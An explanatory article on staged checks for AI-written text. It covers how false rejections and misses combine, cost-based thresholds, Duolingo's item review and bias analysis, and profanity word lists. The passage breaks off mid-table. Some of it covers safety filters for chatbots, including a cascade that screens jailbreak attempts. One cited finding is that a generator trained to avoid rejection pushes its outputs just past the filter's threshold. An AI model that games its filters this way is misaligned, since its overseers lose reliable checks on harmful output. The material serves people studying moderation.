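# Checking AI-generated text in stages before approval: profanity, hate speech, cultural and factual checks, and human review

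## How a validation pipeline works and how its errors combine

A validation pipeline is a fixed series of checks that a text must pass before an organisation approves it. Organisations that publish text from language models use these pipelines because a model can produce drafts far faster than people can read them. Programs run most of the checks, and a person usually does the last one, approving, editing or rejecting the draft. The language-learning company Duolingo checks AI-written exam questions this way. The social network X does something similar with AI-written notes on its users' posts, and a Chinese national standard calls for filters on what AI services write.

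Each check is a stage that sometimes rejects a good text and sometimes lets a bad one through. When several stages run in sequence, these errors combine by simple rules of probability, and the result can surprise someone who knows only each stage's accuracy.

### One draft from generation to approval

Suppose a travel publisher asks a language model for a 200-word description of a harvest festival in a small town. The draft first goes through a profanity check, which in its simplest form compares the text with a list of banned words and phrases. A hate speech check then looks for attacks on people because of their religion, ethnicity or similar traits. This check usually relies on a classifier, a model trained to score text for a particular fault. Some organisations instead use a guard model, a language model trained or instructed to judge whether a text breaks a content policy.

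A cultural check then tests whether the draft suits its intended readers. A joke about a local saint, or the name used for a disputed border region, may be harmless in one country and offensive or unlawful in another. The factual check splits the text into claims, such as the year the festival began, and compares each with sources. If the draft passes all four checks, it goes to an editor.

A stage can pass a draft, reject it, or send it to a person or another model for editing. It can also order a regeneration, in which the generator writes a new draft, or escalate the draft to a human reviewer because the automated decision is uncertain or the stakes are high. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) describes escalation as common on large platforms, where an automated moderator labels each post safe or unsafe and people may review the ones on which its confidence is low.

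*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice between blocking and rewriting flagged text matters. In its experiment on chatbot responses, a filter first blocked every response it flagged. A small language model then rewrote each flagged response once, and the new version went through the same filter. Across 1,250 test conversations, rewriting cut the share that ended in a block from 9.6% to 0.24%, and human annotators judged all 117 rewritten responses that users would have seen to be safe and relevant. The number of harmful responses that got through stayed at 30, because the filter had never flagged them. In some conversations touching on self-harm, rewriting also removed crisis-line details that the original response contained.

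### False rejections, misses and the base rate

A false rejection, or false positive, is an acceptable text that a stage rejects. A miss, or false negative, is a faulty text that a stage passes. The false rejection rate is the share of acceptable texts that a stage rejects, and the miss rate is the share of faulty texts that it passes. Recall is the share of faulty texts that a stage catches, so a stage with a miss rate of 20% has a recall of 80%.

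Precision is the share of a stage's rejected texts that were faulty. It depends on both the stage and the base rate, which is the share of drafts that are faulty before any check. A stage that rejects 3% of acceptable texts will have high precision if half the drafts are faulty and very low precision if one in a thousand is. A precision figure from a test set with a high proportion of faulty texts is therefore a poor guide to precision in ordinary use.

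A classifier also has a threshold, the score above which it rejects a text. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but also rejects more acceptable texts. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on 540,000 tweets, drawn from everything posted publicly on Twitter on one day in September 2022 and labelled by native speakers. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. The researchers tried every threshold on the best available classifier for each language, and none gave both high precision and high recall. About half of the hateful tweets had scores in the top 3.2%. A threshold set at that point would reject about 320 tweets in 10,000 and catch about 15 of the 29 hateful ones, which is a recall of about one half and a precision below 5%. The most common kind of wrongly flagged tweet was profane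 or aggressive but attacked no protected group.

People wrote those tweets. Hateful text is presumably even rarer in drafts from a language model trained to avoid it, so precision would be lower too.

### When every stage can reject

In the plainest arrangement, each stage has the power to reject, and a draft needs a pass from all of them. Write f₁ for the false rejection rate of the profanity stage, f₂ for hate speech, f₃ for the cultural check and f₄ for the factual one. An acceptable draft survives the profanity stage with probability 1 − f₁. To survive the whole series it must have the same luck four times, which, if the stages err independently, has the probability

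(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × (1 − f₃) × (1 − f₄).

Each added stage reduces the share of acceptable drafts that pass the pipeline. If four stages each wrongly reject 3% of acceptable drafts and their errors are independent, 0.97⁴, or about 88.5%, pass and 11.5% are lost. The loss stays close to this figure without independence, as long as the stages mostly reject different drafts. It would be 12% if no acceptable draft failed more than one stage, and 3% if all four stages rejected the same drafts.

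When each stage tests for a different kind of fault, false rejections accumulate across the stages, but each fault still gets only one check. If the festival description gives the wrong founding year, for example, the profanity, hate speech and cultural stages will pass it however good they are, so the chance that the error gets through is the miss rate of the factual stage. Miss rates multiply only when two stages test for the same fault and err independently. Two such fact-checkers that each miss 20% of errors would together miss 4%.

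In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 drafts, 200 are faulty, 50 with each of the four kinds of fault. Each specialist stage catches 80% of its own kind of fault and wrongly rejects 3% of the acceptable drafts that reach it.

| Stage | Acceptable drafts arriving | Wrongly rejected | Faults caught | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 9,800 | 294 | 40 | 10 |
| Hate speech | 9,506 | 285 | 40 | 10 |
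| Cultural | 9,221 | 277 | 40 | 10 |
| Factual | 8,944 | 268 | 40 | 10 |
| Whole pipeline | 9,800 | 1,124 | 160 | 40 |

The pipeline rejects 1,284 drafts, but only 160 of them, about one in eight, are faulty. It approves 8,716, of which 40 are faulty. (The 40 drops to between 36 and 37 if we count faulty drafts rejected by the wrong stage, such as a text with a false date that the profanity filter rejects by mistake.) A person who reads the approved texts as a last safeguard must find one faulty text in every 218, and people tend to overlook faults that rare.

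If all four stages had checked for all four faults, and their errors had been independent, fewer than one of the 200 faulty drafts would have passed. There would still have been 1,124 false rejections.

The assumed catch rate of 80% is modest. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) compared 33 moderation systems in *BELLS-O* and found that the best caught 93% to 96% of harmful content, although their test set left out borderline cases. At a catch rate of 95%, the example pipeline would miss 10 faults instead of 40, but still only one rejection in seven would be correct.

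The false rejection rate affects that proportion far more, and estimates of it vary widely. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposal for protecting government chatbots, estimates a combined rate of 7.8% for its stacked layers if each could block a query on its own, and calls that unacceptable for a public service. It proposes that each flag instead add to a running risk score, without blocking anything by itself. If 30% of flagged queries ended in a block, the estimated rate would fall below 3%.

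Measured false rejection rates on ordinary traffic can be much lower. When Hu and colleagues replayed 150,454 real inputs through their filters, safe prompts that were blocked made up about 0.1% of the total, compared with 2% to 5% on their test set, which deliberately included many harmful prompts. Automatic graders labelled the replayed inputs, so the 0.1% figure is uncertain. If each stage in the worked example rejected 0.1% of acceptable drafts, the pipeline would lose 39 of them instead of 1,124, and four in five rejections would be correct. An organisation has to measure false rejections on its own ordinary drafts to know which rate is closer to its own.

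The same researchers also tested two stages that screen for the same kind of fault, with one filter checking the user's prompt before it reached a chatbot and another checking the chatbot's response. On 5,654 public prompts, the input filter alone blocked 110 safe ones and the response filter alone blocked 81. Together they blocked 170, close to the 191 expected if they never blocked the same safe prompt. Without any filter, 75 harmful responses reached the user. The input filter cut this to 16, the response filter to 35, and both together to 11. If the two filters' misses had been independent, 7 or 8 would have remained. These counts are small, but the pattern was the same on the researchers' own 1,250 conversations. The pair's false rejections nearly equaled the sum of each filter's own, and its misses fell somewhat less than independence would imply.

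Models trained on similar data tend to fail on the same texts, so combining them catches fewer errors than combining independent models would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine language models from seven developers to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. By a standard formula for correlated samples, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

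People themselves disagree about many of those items, so the result may not carry over unchanged to profanity or false dates, but it gives a sense of scale. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. If two fact-checkers each missed 20% of faults and their errors were correlated to that degree, they would both miss (0.2 × 0.2) + (0.39 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 10% of faults, compared with 4% if their errors were independent.

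### Cascades and regeneration

A cascade saves computing power and people's time by using a quick check to decide the clear cases and passing only the doubtful ones to a more demanding check, such as a larger model or a person. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues built one to screen prompts for attempts to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules (*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, 2026). With a threshold of 0.5 and a margin of 0.15, a stage blocks prompts that score above 0.65, allows those that score below 0.35 and escalates the rest to the next stage.

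A faulty text can therefore get through a cascade if the first check confidently passes it, or if the first check is unsure and the second passes it. Improving the second check does not prevent the first check's confident mistakes, whether it passes a faulty text or rejects an acceptable one, because those texts never reach the second check.

Widening the margin sends more texts to the more expensive check, which adds expense but corrects errors only if that check is right where the cheap one is wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared a cheap classifier-like model with several more expensive language models at grading essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. On the cheap model's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent.

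In regeneration, the system discards any draft that a stage rejects and asks the generator for another, repeating this until one passes. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used this method to protect the 283 participants in a user study for *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. A moderation classifier screened every chatbot response, including the replacements for those it flagged. Participants also had a button for reporting bad content, and none of them used it.

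Regenerating rejected drafts is attractive to an organisation because a false rejection then only requires another draft, but it doesn't reduce the share of faulty texts among those approved. In the worked example, 2% of drafts are faulty, and the checks pass 20% of these and 88.5% of the acceptable ones, so 0.46% of the approved drafts are faulty. If each new draft comes independently from the same generator, this share is the same in the tenth round as in the first. A publisher who regenerates until 10,000 texts are approved ends up with about 46 faulty ones.

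On difficult subjects the outcome is much worse. If half of the generator's drafts are faulty, about 18% of the approved texts will be faulty, and the system will need more attempts to produce them. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in code. They let language models write programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then ran the passing programs through a much more thorough set. Problems that took more attempts tended to be harder, and a larger share of their passing programs were wrong. When the researchers assigned a penalty to each wrong program that passed the basic tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for a weak model with a high enough penalty it was zero. Prose has no equivalent of a thorough test suite, so the same failures would be harder to notice.

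Ball and Haupt (2025) argue in *Don't Walk the Line* that training the generator to avoid rejection increases both false rejections and misses. Outputs gather just on the permitted side of the threshold, where the classifier is least reliable. They tried rewarding the generator for text that scores far from the threshold in either direction, to make the filter's decision easier. In tests on four models, another language model judged the text that passed the filter to be less harmful in every case.

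### Where to set the threshold

Since no threshold removes both kinds of mistake, an organisation has to decide what each is worth. Let C_false be the cost of rejecting an acceptable text and C_harm the cost of publishing a faulty one, and let p be the probability that a given draft is faulty. Rejecting the draft is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Approving it has an expected cost of p × C_harm. Rejection is the cheaper choice when

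p > C_false / (C_false + C_harm).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out this rule. If publishing a faulty text is 20 times as bad as losing an acceptable one, the organisation should reject any draft whose probability of being faulty is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. It should therefore reject a draft that is 95% likely to be fine. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

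By this measure, the example pipeline prevents more harm than it causes, despite its false rejections. If a lost acceptable draft counts as one unit of harm and a published fault as 20, the 200 faults would do 4,000 units of harm with no checks. With the pipeline, the 1,124 false rejections and 40 missed faults together do 1,924. By the same calculation, a single stage that wrongly rejects 294 drafts and catches 80% of its faults reduces total harm only if more than about 18 such faults occur in 10,000 drafts. If the fault is rarer, the stage does more harm than it prevents unless its threshold is raised or the fault is much more serious than the others.

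Errors at different stages rarely do equal harm. A slur in a school exam is more harmful than a festival dated one year too early, which is a reason to set a separate threshold for each stage. If a replacement draft costs almost nothing to generate, C_false also shrinks, and it makes sense to reject text on weaker suspicion.

The rule requires p to be a true probability, but many classifiers do not produce accurate ones, as Ling and Sheng (2008) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*. Even a score that was accurate in training becomes inaccurate when the base rate changes. Suppose a classifier trained on a collection in which half of the texts were hateful gives a draft a score of 0.9. In that collection, the score meant odds of 9 to 1 that a text was hateful. In the worked example, only 50 of 10,000 drafts are hateful, which is odds of 1 to 199. Elkan shows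 how to correct for the difference, assuming that only the base rate has changed. The corrected odds are 9 to 199, a probability of 4.3%, so the rule would approve the draft.

Ling and Sheng describe a simpler method for cases where the probabilities are not trusted. It tries many thresholds on labelled examples and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. The classifier only has to rank texts in roughly the right order, which the hate speech classifiers tested by Tonneau and colleagues could do, even though none of them could cleanly separate hateful from harmless tweets. The labelled examples have to resemble the drafts that the pipeline will check, including in how few are faulty.

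## The Duolingo English Test: AI-written questions from generation to approval

The Duolingo English Test is an online exam that takes about an hour and needs no test centre. People mostly take it to show universities that their English is good enough for admission, and more than 5,900 academic programmes accept it. Software picks many of the questions during the exam based on how well the person has done so far, and two people are unlikely to see the same question. This requires far more questions than a team of writers could easily produce, so Duolingo has language models write them. A misleading or upsetting question can lower a score that someone needs for a university place, so the company has good reason to check each one.

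Duolingo checks questions for its English Test with a word list, automated bias checks, fact-checking and human review. Unlike most publishers, it can also analyse how hundreds of people answered a question once it is in use. These answers sometimes reveal faults that every earlier stage missed.

### The pipeline in 2025

Naismith, Cardwell and colleagues (2025) describe the pipeline in *Duolingo English Test*, the July 2025 edition of the exam's technical manual. Duolingo revises the manual regularly, so details may have changed. Engineers first write a prompt for each type of question and refine it until few of the results are unusable. The model can then quickly produce hundreds or thousands of questions, which test developers call items.

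New items first go through automated filters, which catch obvious language errors. Language models flag wording that may be biased or discriminatory, and a word list blocks items containing terms unacceptable in any context, such as the names of specific acts of violence. Limiting the list to such terms should keep false rejections low, but a word list cannot catch an offensive idea expressed in ordinary words.

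In the next stage, item quality review, subject experts check each item's English, its facts and the pronunciation in any recordings, and can edit the item. Fact-checking matters even in a language exam because a false statement may confuse or distract test takers and lower their scores for a reason unrelated to English. In *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality*, an earlier description of the process, Burstein, LaFlair and colleagues (2024) assign the fact-checking to human fairness reviewers instead. They add that reviewers of AI-written items have to watch for hallucinations, statements made up by a model, which are unlikely in items written by people.

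Fairness and bias review comes next. Two or three people check each item against Duolingo's internal guidelines, looking for anything that would help or hurt some test takers for reasons other than their English. An item might require technical knowledge or familiarity with one country's customs, or contain a stereotype or a description of violence that upsets some readers. Duolingo chooses reviewers from different countries, language backgrounds and kinds of work. If they flag an item, the company edits it or leaves it out of the exam.

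The fairness reviewers' ratings also help Duolingo improve its automated flags. Burstein and colleagues describe a wider feedback loop, in which reviewers' comments lead to changes in the prompts, the filters and the review guidelines. If the loop works, later stages should find fewer faults over time. A falling rejection rate at the fairness stage could result from better drafts, better filters or less careful reviewers, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

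Duolingo supervises its reviewers through software called the item factory. The software assigns the work and records how long each review takes, how many edits each item receives and how often reviewers agree. It also mixes training items into normal assignments so managers can monitor reviewers' consistency and give them feedback.

Slides from Duolingo (2024) show the remaining steps. Items that pass both human reviews go into a pilot, and those that do well enough go live. The company then analyses the answers for signs of bias and sends suspect items to a second fairness review, so an item can leave the exam long after reviewers have approved it. A team also meets weekly to review statistics on the whole exam, including how hard each item is, how long people take to answer it and how often it appears. Software flags unusual results, and the team decides whether each flag is a false alarm.

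Duolingo's standards for responsible AI, updated in August 2025, also include a goal of evaluating the AI that creates the items. Later checks can only reject or repair what that AI produces. Cushing (2025) argues in *Testing Academic Language Proficiency* that Duolingo's commitment to automated writing and scoring limits how much of academic English its exam can cover. According to Cushing, the competing TOEFL iBT exam has more academic material, including long reading and listening passages. ETS, the company behind TOEFL, published Cushing's report. Naismith and colleagues give a correlation of 0.71 between scores on the two exams among 328 people. This means that the exams rank people in broadly similar ways, but it doesn't show whether they cover academic English equally well.

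### The reading pilot of 2022

The manual does not give the number of items that each review stage rejects. Duolingo's researchers have published these counts for two earlier pilots, both using versions of GPT-3, a model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the rates are outdated, but they show each stage's share of the rejections.

In *The interactive reading task*, Attali, Runge and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write more than 14,000 news, explanatory and narrative passages. Each prompt contained a topic and three to five examples. Automated filters kept passages of 100 to 175 words with 5 to 20 sentences, and removed any that repeated a sequence of eight words or contained a term from a standard list of offensive words.

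Another filter looked for sentences that made little sense where they stood. A language model can assign each word a probability given the text before it. For a sentence of n words, the filter calculated

−(1/n) × [log P(word 1) + log P(word 2) + … + log P(word n)].

A high value means the words were improbable in that position. The filter removed a whole passage if a single sentence exceeded the limit, which the researchers set after reading examples themselves. This kind of filter checks only coherence, so a fluent but false sentence can easily pass.

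The researchers then sampled 800 of the surviving passages and generated questions that asked test takers to fill gaps, choose a missing sentence or pick a title, among other tasks. Another model estimated whether the passage contained an answer to each comprehension question, and the software dropped questions that probably had none. The software could not make suitable questions and wrong options for 11 passages, which left 789 for human review. Most of the drop from 14,000 passages to 789 came from sampling, so it is not a rejection rate.

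Eighteen reviewers took part. Every passage and its questions received at least three content reviews and two fairness reviews, and 454 of the 789 passages (58%) passed. Review took about 15 minutes per passage, or 26 minutes for each one kept. The usual rule was to discard any passage that needed more than a few minor edits. This makes sense when a replacement costs almost nothing to generate, but many of the 335 rejected passages may have been repairable.

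Duolingo then gave the approved passages to people taking its free practice test. Over 21 days they completed nearly 200,000 sessions, giving an average of 425 answers for each of 5,246 items. To measure how well each item separated stronger from weaker test takers, the researchers correlated people's results on the item with their total scores. For 6% of the items this correlation was below 0.1, meaning they barely separated stronger from weaker test takers. The practice test was short and had no other reading section, which lowers such correlations.

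About 3% of the wrong options drew test takers with a higher average score than those who chose the official answer. This can happen when a wrong option is defensible or the official answer is doubtful. Removing those options cut the share of weak items from 6% to 2%. At least five people had reviewed each of these items before any test taker saw it.

### The listening pilot of 2024

*A generative AI-driven interactive listening assessment task* (Runge, Attali and colleagues, 2024) describes the second pilot, which involved a harder kind of item. The test taker plays a student in a conversation with a professor or another student, hears each of the other person's lines and picks the best reply from several options. GPT-3 wrote nearly 125,000 conversations, and the wrong options came from other conversations.

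Even before the review began, it was clear that the model used the same academic subjects too often. Of the scenarios that mentioned a subject, over 90% used one of just 25. The researchers had GPT-3 rewrite scenarios for underrepresented subjects, and the share of the top 25 in the new set fell to 31%. Checking drafts one at a time cannot catch this kind of repetition, because each conversation may be acceptable by itself.

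The researchers selected 900 conversations for human review. Ten reviewers first checked each task for logic and clarity, confirmed that the intended reply was correct and chose the best four of up to six wrong options, editing as they went. Four more experienced reviewers then checked the edits. The reviewers abandoned any task that needed more than 20 minutes of repair. Three fairness reviewers then passed or failed each remaining task, and other staff checked the computer-generated speech, correcting 477 of 3,245 spoken lines.

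| Stage | Tasks arriving | Tasks lost | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item quality review | 900 | 175 | 25 minutes, then 9 for checking the edits |
| Fairness and bias review | 725 | 6 | 9 minutes across three reviewers |
| Audio review, final edits and adjudication | 719 | 6 | 4.5 minutes, plus 8 for about half of the tasks |

Of the 900 tasks, 713 (79%) went into the pilot. Six or seven people had reviewed each one, spending about an hour on it in total. The survival rate was higher than in the reading pilot, but the listening team would spend up to 20 minutes repairing a task that the reading team would usually have thrown away, so the difference doesn't show that GPT-3 wrote better conversations than passages.

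The ten reviewers in the first phase followed the same guidelines, but their average edit rates ranged from 25% to 48%. Differences between reviewers explained 59% of the variation in how much the text changed. Reviewers who edited more also tended to produce easier questions, with a correlation of 0.71 across the ten. Runge and colleagues suggest that reviewers may remove what makes a question tricky. Editing a question to make it clearer may therefore change its difficulty unintentionally. The effect on any single question was small, as the choice of reviewer explained only about 2% of the variation in difficulty.

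The evidence that editing improved the questions is mixed. Heavily edited wrong options separated strong from weak test takers slightly better than unedited ones, and the 202 options that reviewers wrote from scratch did best. But once the researchers accounted for other features of the options, such as their similarity to the correct reply, the amount of editing no longer had a significant effect. Every task in the pilot had passed review, so the experiment could not compare them with unreviewed tasks. The clearest benefit of review was probably that it kept tasks with contradictions and wrong answers from reaching test takers.

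### What six rejections can tell us

The fairness reviewers rejected fewer than 1% of the tasks they saw. At nine minutes a task, this comes to roughly 18 hours of reading for each rejection. The low rejection rate doesn't show that the review accomplished little, or that the approved tasks were almost free of bias.

The item quality reviewers in the previous stage were also trained in the fairness guidelines and had already edited out content that clearly broke them, which Runge and colleagues list among the main reasons for edits. The fairness reviewers received only the problems that these reviewers had overlooked or considered acceptable. Their six rejections therefore reflect only what fairness review added after item quality review. If fairness review had come first, it would presumably have rejected more, and the item quality reviewers would have found fewer fairness problems to edit.

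The number of unfair tasks the reviewers passed also can't be worked out from the six rejections. Suppose all six were correct. If eight unfair tasks reached the reviewers, they caught three-quarters of them. If 60 did, they caught a tenth, and 54 went on to test takers. Duolingo could estimate the share caught by mixing in tasks with known faults and counting how many the reviewers pass. The item factory already mixes in training items, so this would require little change, but the result would apply only to faults that someone already knew how to recognise.

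### Differential item functioning

Live answers can reveal some of the faults that nobody recognised. The standard method looks for differential item functioning, or DIF, which occurs when people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering an item correctly. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) traces the idea to the 1970s and quotes a definition from 1979, by which an unbiased item satisfies

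P(correct | ability, group A) = P(correct | ability, group B)

at every level of ability.

If 70% of one group and 60% of another answer an item correctly, the first group may simply know more English. The item shows DIF only if a gap remains between members of the two groups who have the same ability. Duolingo gives the example of a picture of a cricket match, which Indian test takers may describe at greater length than others whose English is just as good.

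Duolingo tests for DIF with regression. In a common version, p is the probability of a correct answer, and the analyst fits the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × ability + c × group,

where group is 0 for one set of people and 1 for the other. If c is zero, membership of the group makes no difference once the equation has accounted for ability. If c is −0.5, a person in the second group has a 59% chance of answering correctly where an equally able person in the first has 70%. A further term can test whether the gap is wider at some levels of ability than at others.

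Naismith and colleagues explain that statisticians and subject experts examine each item this test flags. They keep the item if the difference is small or the item is fair and relevant, and revise or retire it if the difference is large and has no good justification. For example, Spanish speakers might find the word "facilitate" easier than equally proficient Mandarin speakers do, because Spanish has a similar word. The experts could reasonably keep that item because the word belongs in an exam of academic English.

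DIF analysis can also reject fair items and miss biased ones. If Duolingo tested the 5,246 items of the reading pilot for one pair of groups at the usual 5% significance level, it would flag about 262 by chance even if none were biased. The company tries to limit such flags by considering several background characteristics together, so that a difference due to age, for example, does not look like one due to nationality. Biased items are easier to miss when a group is small. If 10% of an item's 425 answers came from one country, the analysis would have only about 43 answers from that group, and a gap of 11 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

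Another weakness of the analysis is how it measures ability. Analysts can't observe ability directly, so they usually match people by their scores, often on the same exam that contains the item. If every item disadvantaged a group to the same degree, the group's scores would fall too, and people with equal scores would appear to do equally well on each item. The analysis would miss this unfairness because it only detects items that are unusual for the exam.

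*Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) describes a related problem in an exam with few writing items. If girls do relatively better on those items and boys on the rest, the analysis flags only the writing items because there are fewer of them. Reviewers may then find no biased wording in the flagged items, which could explain why such reviews are often inconclusive.

### Bias in items that people had passed as fair

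In a study reported in 2023, Duolingo's researchers looked for DIF in human-written and AI-written items from the live exam. Human reviewers had already checked both sets for fairness and bias. Both sets still showed DIF, in similar amounts overall, although the amounts differed for particular groups of test takers. The researchers concluded that reviewers cannot identify every bias in advance, whether a person or AI wrote the item, and recommended choosing reviewers who reflect the diversity of the people taking the exam.

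A better language model should make fewer factual mistakes and write fewer confusing questions, but it may not remove this kind of bias, since items by human writers had about as much of it. Reviewers look for visible faults, so they can miss DIF that comes from an ordinary topic one group happens to have discussed more at school.

Four Duolingo researchers, Jacqueline Church, Will Belzak, Yigal Attali and Yena Park, tested in 2025 whether trained reviewers could identify items with DIF. They compared the reviewers' judgements with a regression that used overall exam scores to measure ability. According to Duolingo's summary of the conference where they presented the work, reviewers detected differences between men and women more easily than differences between nationalities. The researchers think people around the world are more aware of gender fairness issues. Items with images were also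 slightly easier to judge.

The summary gives no detection rates, but it does describe a writing prompt about academic preferences that turned out to favour Chinese test takers. Church said the team would not have flagged it as a problem. Adding a third or fourth reviewer of the same kind would probably not have helped, because people who share a blind spot make correlated errors, as Kohli's nine language models did. This supports the 2023 advice to recruit reviewers from more of the groups that take the exam, although neither study measured how much this reduces misses.

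Software might find some of these items before any test taker sees them. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* describes language models that predict DIF from an item's wording, which would help most with groups too small for the usual statistics. But the models were trained on human-written items that had already passed strict bias reviews, so they may be poor at detecting bias in AI-written items, even when it would be obvious to a person. *Identifying Fairness Issues in Automatically Generated Testing Content* (Stowe, 2024) tested classifiers on 601 generated texts. The best had an F1 score of 0.79, a measure that combines precision and recall. That classifier learned from people's fairness judgements, so it would tend to miss the same problems they do.

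### Expert reviews in Kazakhstan and in clinical pathology

In two reviews published in 2026, experts at other institutions judged AI-written questions. Abdrasilov, Niyazov and colleagues (2026) work at the centre that runs Kazakhstan's national school-leaving and university entrance test. In *Generation of Kazakhstan's unified national testing variants using AI*, they took 120 existing mathematics questions and had two language models write new versions in Kazakh. The models could change the numbers and the setting but had to keep the method of solution. For example, a question on the value of |−10| + 7 became one on the value of |−15| − 8.

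A program then solved each new question and compared the result with the language model's answer. If they differed, the system generated the question again or a person corrected it. After this, two experts independently reviewed each of the 200 resulting questions, and a third person settled disagreements. They rejected 5 questions (2.5%), corrected 94 (47%) and accepted 101 (50.5%) unchanged. Most of the problems concerned difficulty or wording. In interviews, the experts also complained that many wrong options looked like random arithmetic slips, whereas a good wrong option reflects a mistake that pupils make.

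*Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated multiple-choice questions in clinical pathology* (Ould Ismail, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 260 questions that GPT-4 wrote for weekly teaching sessions at an American hospital. The sessions were for doctors training in laboratory medicine. A single specialist reviewed most of the questions. The reviewers discarded 66 (25.4%), edited 86 (33.1%) and kept 108 (41.5%) unchanged.

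Most of the discarded questions were unsuitable rather than wrong. Reviewers found 42% of them too easy, too hard or too obscure, and another 29% had the wrong educational focus. Technical problems, such as the lack of a correct option, accounted for 21% (14 questions, or about 5% of all those reviewed). The reviewers also repaired some questions with wrong answers, so the original error rate was higher than 5%. Results varied widely by subject. In molecular pathology, 60% of the questions needed no changes, while in clinical microbiology the reviewers discarded 42%.

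| Review | Drafts | Automated checks beforehand | Reviewers per draft | Rejected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attali and colleagues, reading passages | 789 | Length, repetition, offensive words, likelihood, quality of questions | At least 5 | 42% | No figure |
| Runge and colleagues, listening tasks | 900 | Length and structure, plausibility of wrong options | 6 or 7 | 21% | No figure |
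| Abdrasilov and colleagues, mathematics questions | 200 | Calculation of the answer | 2 | 2.5% | 47% |
| Ould Ismail and colleagues, pathology questions | 260 | None described | Usually 1 | 25.4% | 33.1% |

Changing the numbers in a proven mathematics question is much easier than inventing a patient and a laboratory problem. The automated check in Kazakhstan had also removed or repaired questions with wrong answers before the experts started counting, whereas the pathology reviewers saw such errors themselves and recorded some of them as discards. These figures therefore don't show that the Kazakh system writes questions ten times as well as GPT-4.

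Reviewers also differed in what they were willing to repair. A question that was too easy could be corrected in Kazakhstan but discarded in the hospital, where the specialist was preparing a particular session and could use another question. When rejected and corrected questions are counted together, the two reviews are much closer, at 49.5% and 58.5%.

Even with identical procedures, a rejection rate would not show how good the drafts were. Let b be the base rate of faulty drafts, m the miss rate and f the false rejection rate. The share of drafts that a review rejects is then

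b × (1 − m) + (1 − b) × f.

If reviewers miss a fifth of the faulty questions, the pathology review's 25.4% rejection rate could mean that 30% of the questions were faulty and reviewers wrongly rejected 2% of the good ones. It would fit about equally well if 10% were faulty and reviewers wrongly rejected 19% of the good ones. Agreement between reviewers helps a little to rule out arbitrary decisions. In Kazakhstan, the two experts' first verdicts had an agreement score of 0.78, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But experts can agree and both be wrong, as the items with DIF at Duolingo show.

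Neither 2026 review analysed answers from a live exam. Such answers could show whether pupils in Kazakhstan ever choose the wrong options that the experts disliked, and whether the corrected questions are as hard as the originals. A fair comparison with human writers would also need the same people to answer both kinds of question. IEA (2025), the organisation behind the TIMSS school tests, did this by mixing AI-written mathematics and science questions for nine- and ten-year-olds with original TIMSS questions in a single field test. It kept human editing light so that the results would reflect the models' work more than the editors'.

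## Profanity word lists: the filter behind the C4 training corpus

A word list usually takes fewer resources than any other stage in a validation pipeline. It needs no training data and always gives the same result for the same text. But it compares only spelling, so it can't distinguish an insult from a surname or medical term spelled the same way.

The best-documented use of a profanity word list is in C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a collection of web pages that Google engineers compiled in 2019 to train language models. They dropped every page that contained any word on a public list, and other researchers later examined what the filter had removed. People wrote most of those pages, so the rejection rates don't apply to AI-written drafts, but the matching works the same way on both. Duolingo used such a list on GPT-3's passages in its reading pilot. GitHub Copilot, an AI programming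 assistant, came with a list of 1,170 banned words, according to NYU Tandon's *Banned*. The researcher Brendan Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries were there more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users.

### How matching works

Most filters first normalise the text, reducing different ways of writing a word to one form. PyPI's *LeoProfanity*, a small filter for Python programs, ignores capitalisation, so "BoOb" matches "boob". Some filters also replace symbols with the letters they resemble, or ignore spaces. These steps catch more disguised words but add false rejections. For example, "as suspected" contains "ass" once the space is removed.

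The program then looks for matches. Substring matching finds the listed letters anywhere, even inside a longer word. In April 1996, a filter of this kind at the internet provider AOL stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts, because the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscenity. Programmers still call this the Scunthorpe problem. Whole-word matching avoids it by requiring the listed word to stand alone, so *LeoProfanity*, for example, passes "Buy classic watches online".

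C4's filter also matched whole words. Its code, which Hugging Face has hosted, put each line into lower case and searched for

(not a letter) + listed word + (not a letter),

where a letter means a to z. One match was enough to drop the page.

Many filters also have a list of exceptions. In 2008 the free wireless service in Whakatāne, New Zealand, blocked searches for the town's name. The filter compared sounds as well as spelling, and "wh" in Māori is usually pronounced like an "f". The town added its name to the exceptions. This fix depends on someone noticing the error, which is unlikely if a pipeline discards rejected drafts without showing them to anyone.

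Finally, the program masks the word, rejects the text or sends it to a person. Masking or replacing words may be good enough for live chat, but it can ruin text meant for publication. In 2008 the news site OneNewsNow automatically changed "gay" to "homosexual" and ran a story that called the sprinter Tyson Gay "Tyson Homosexual".

### What whole-word matching cures

| Text | Listed word | Substring matching | Whole-word matching |
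|---|---|---|---|
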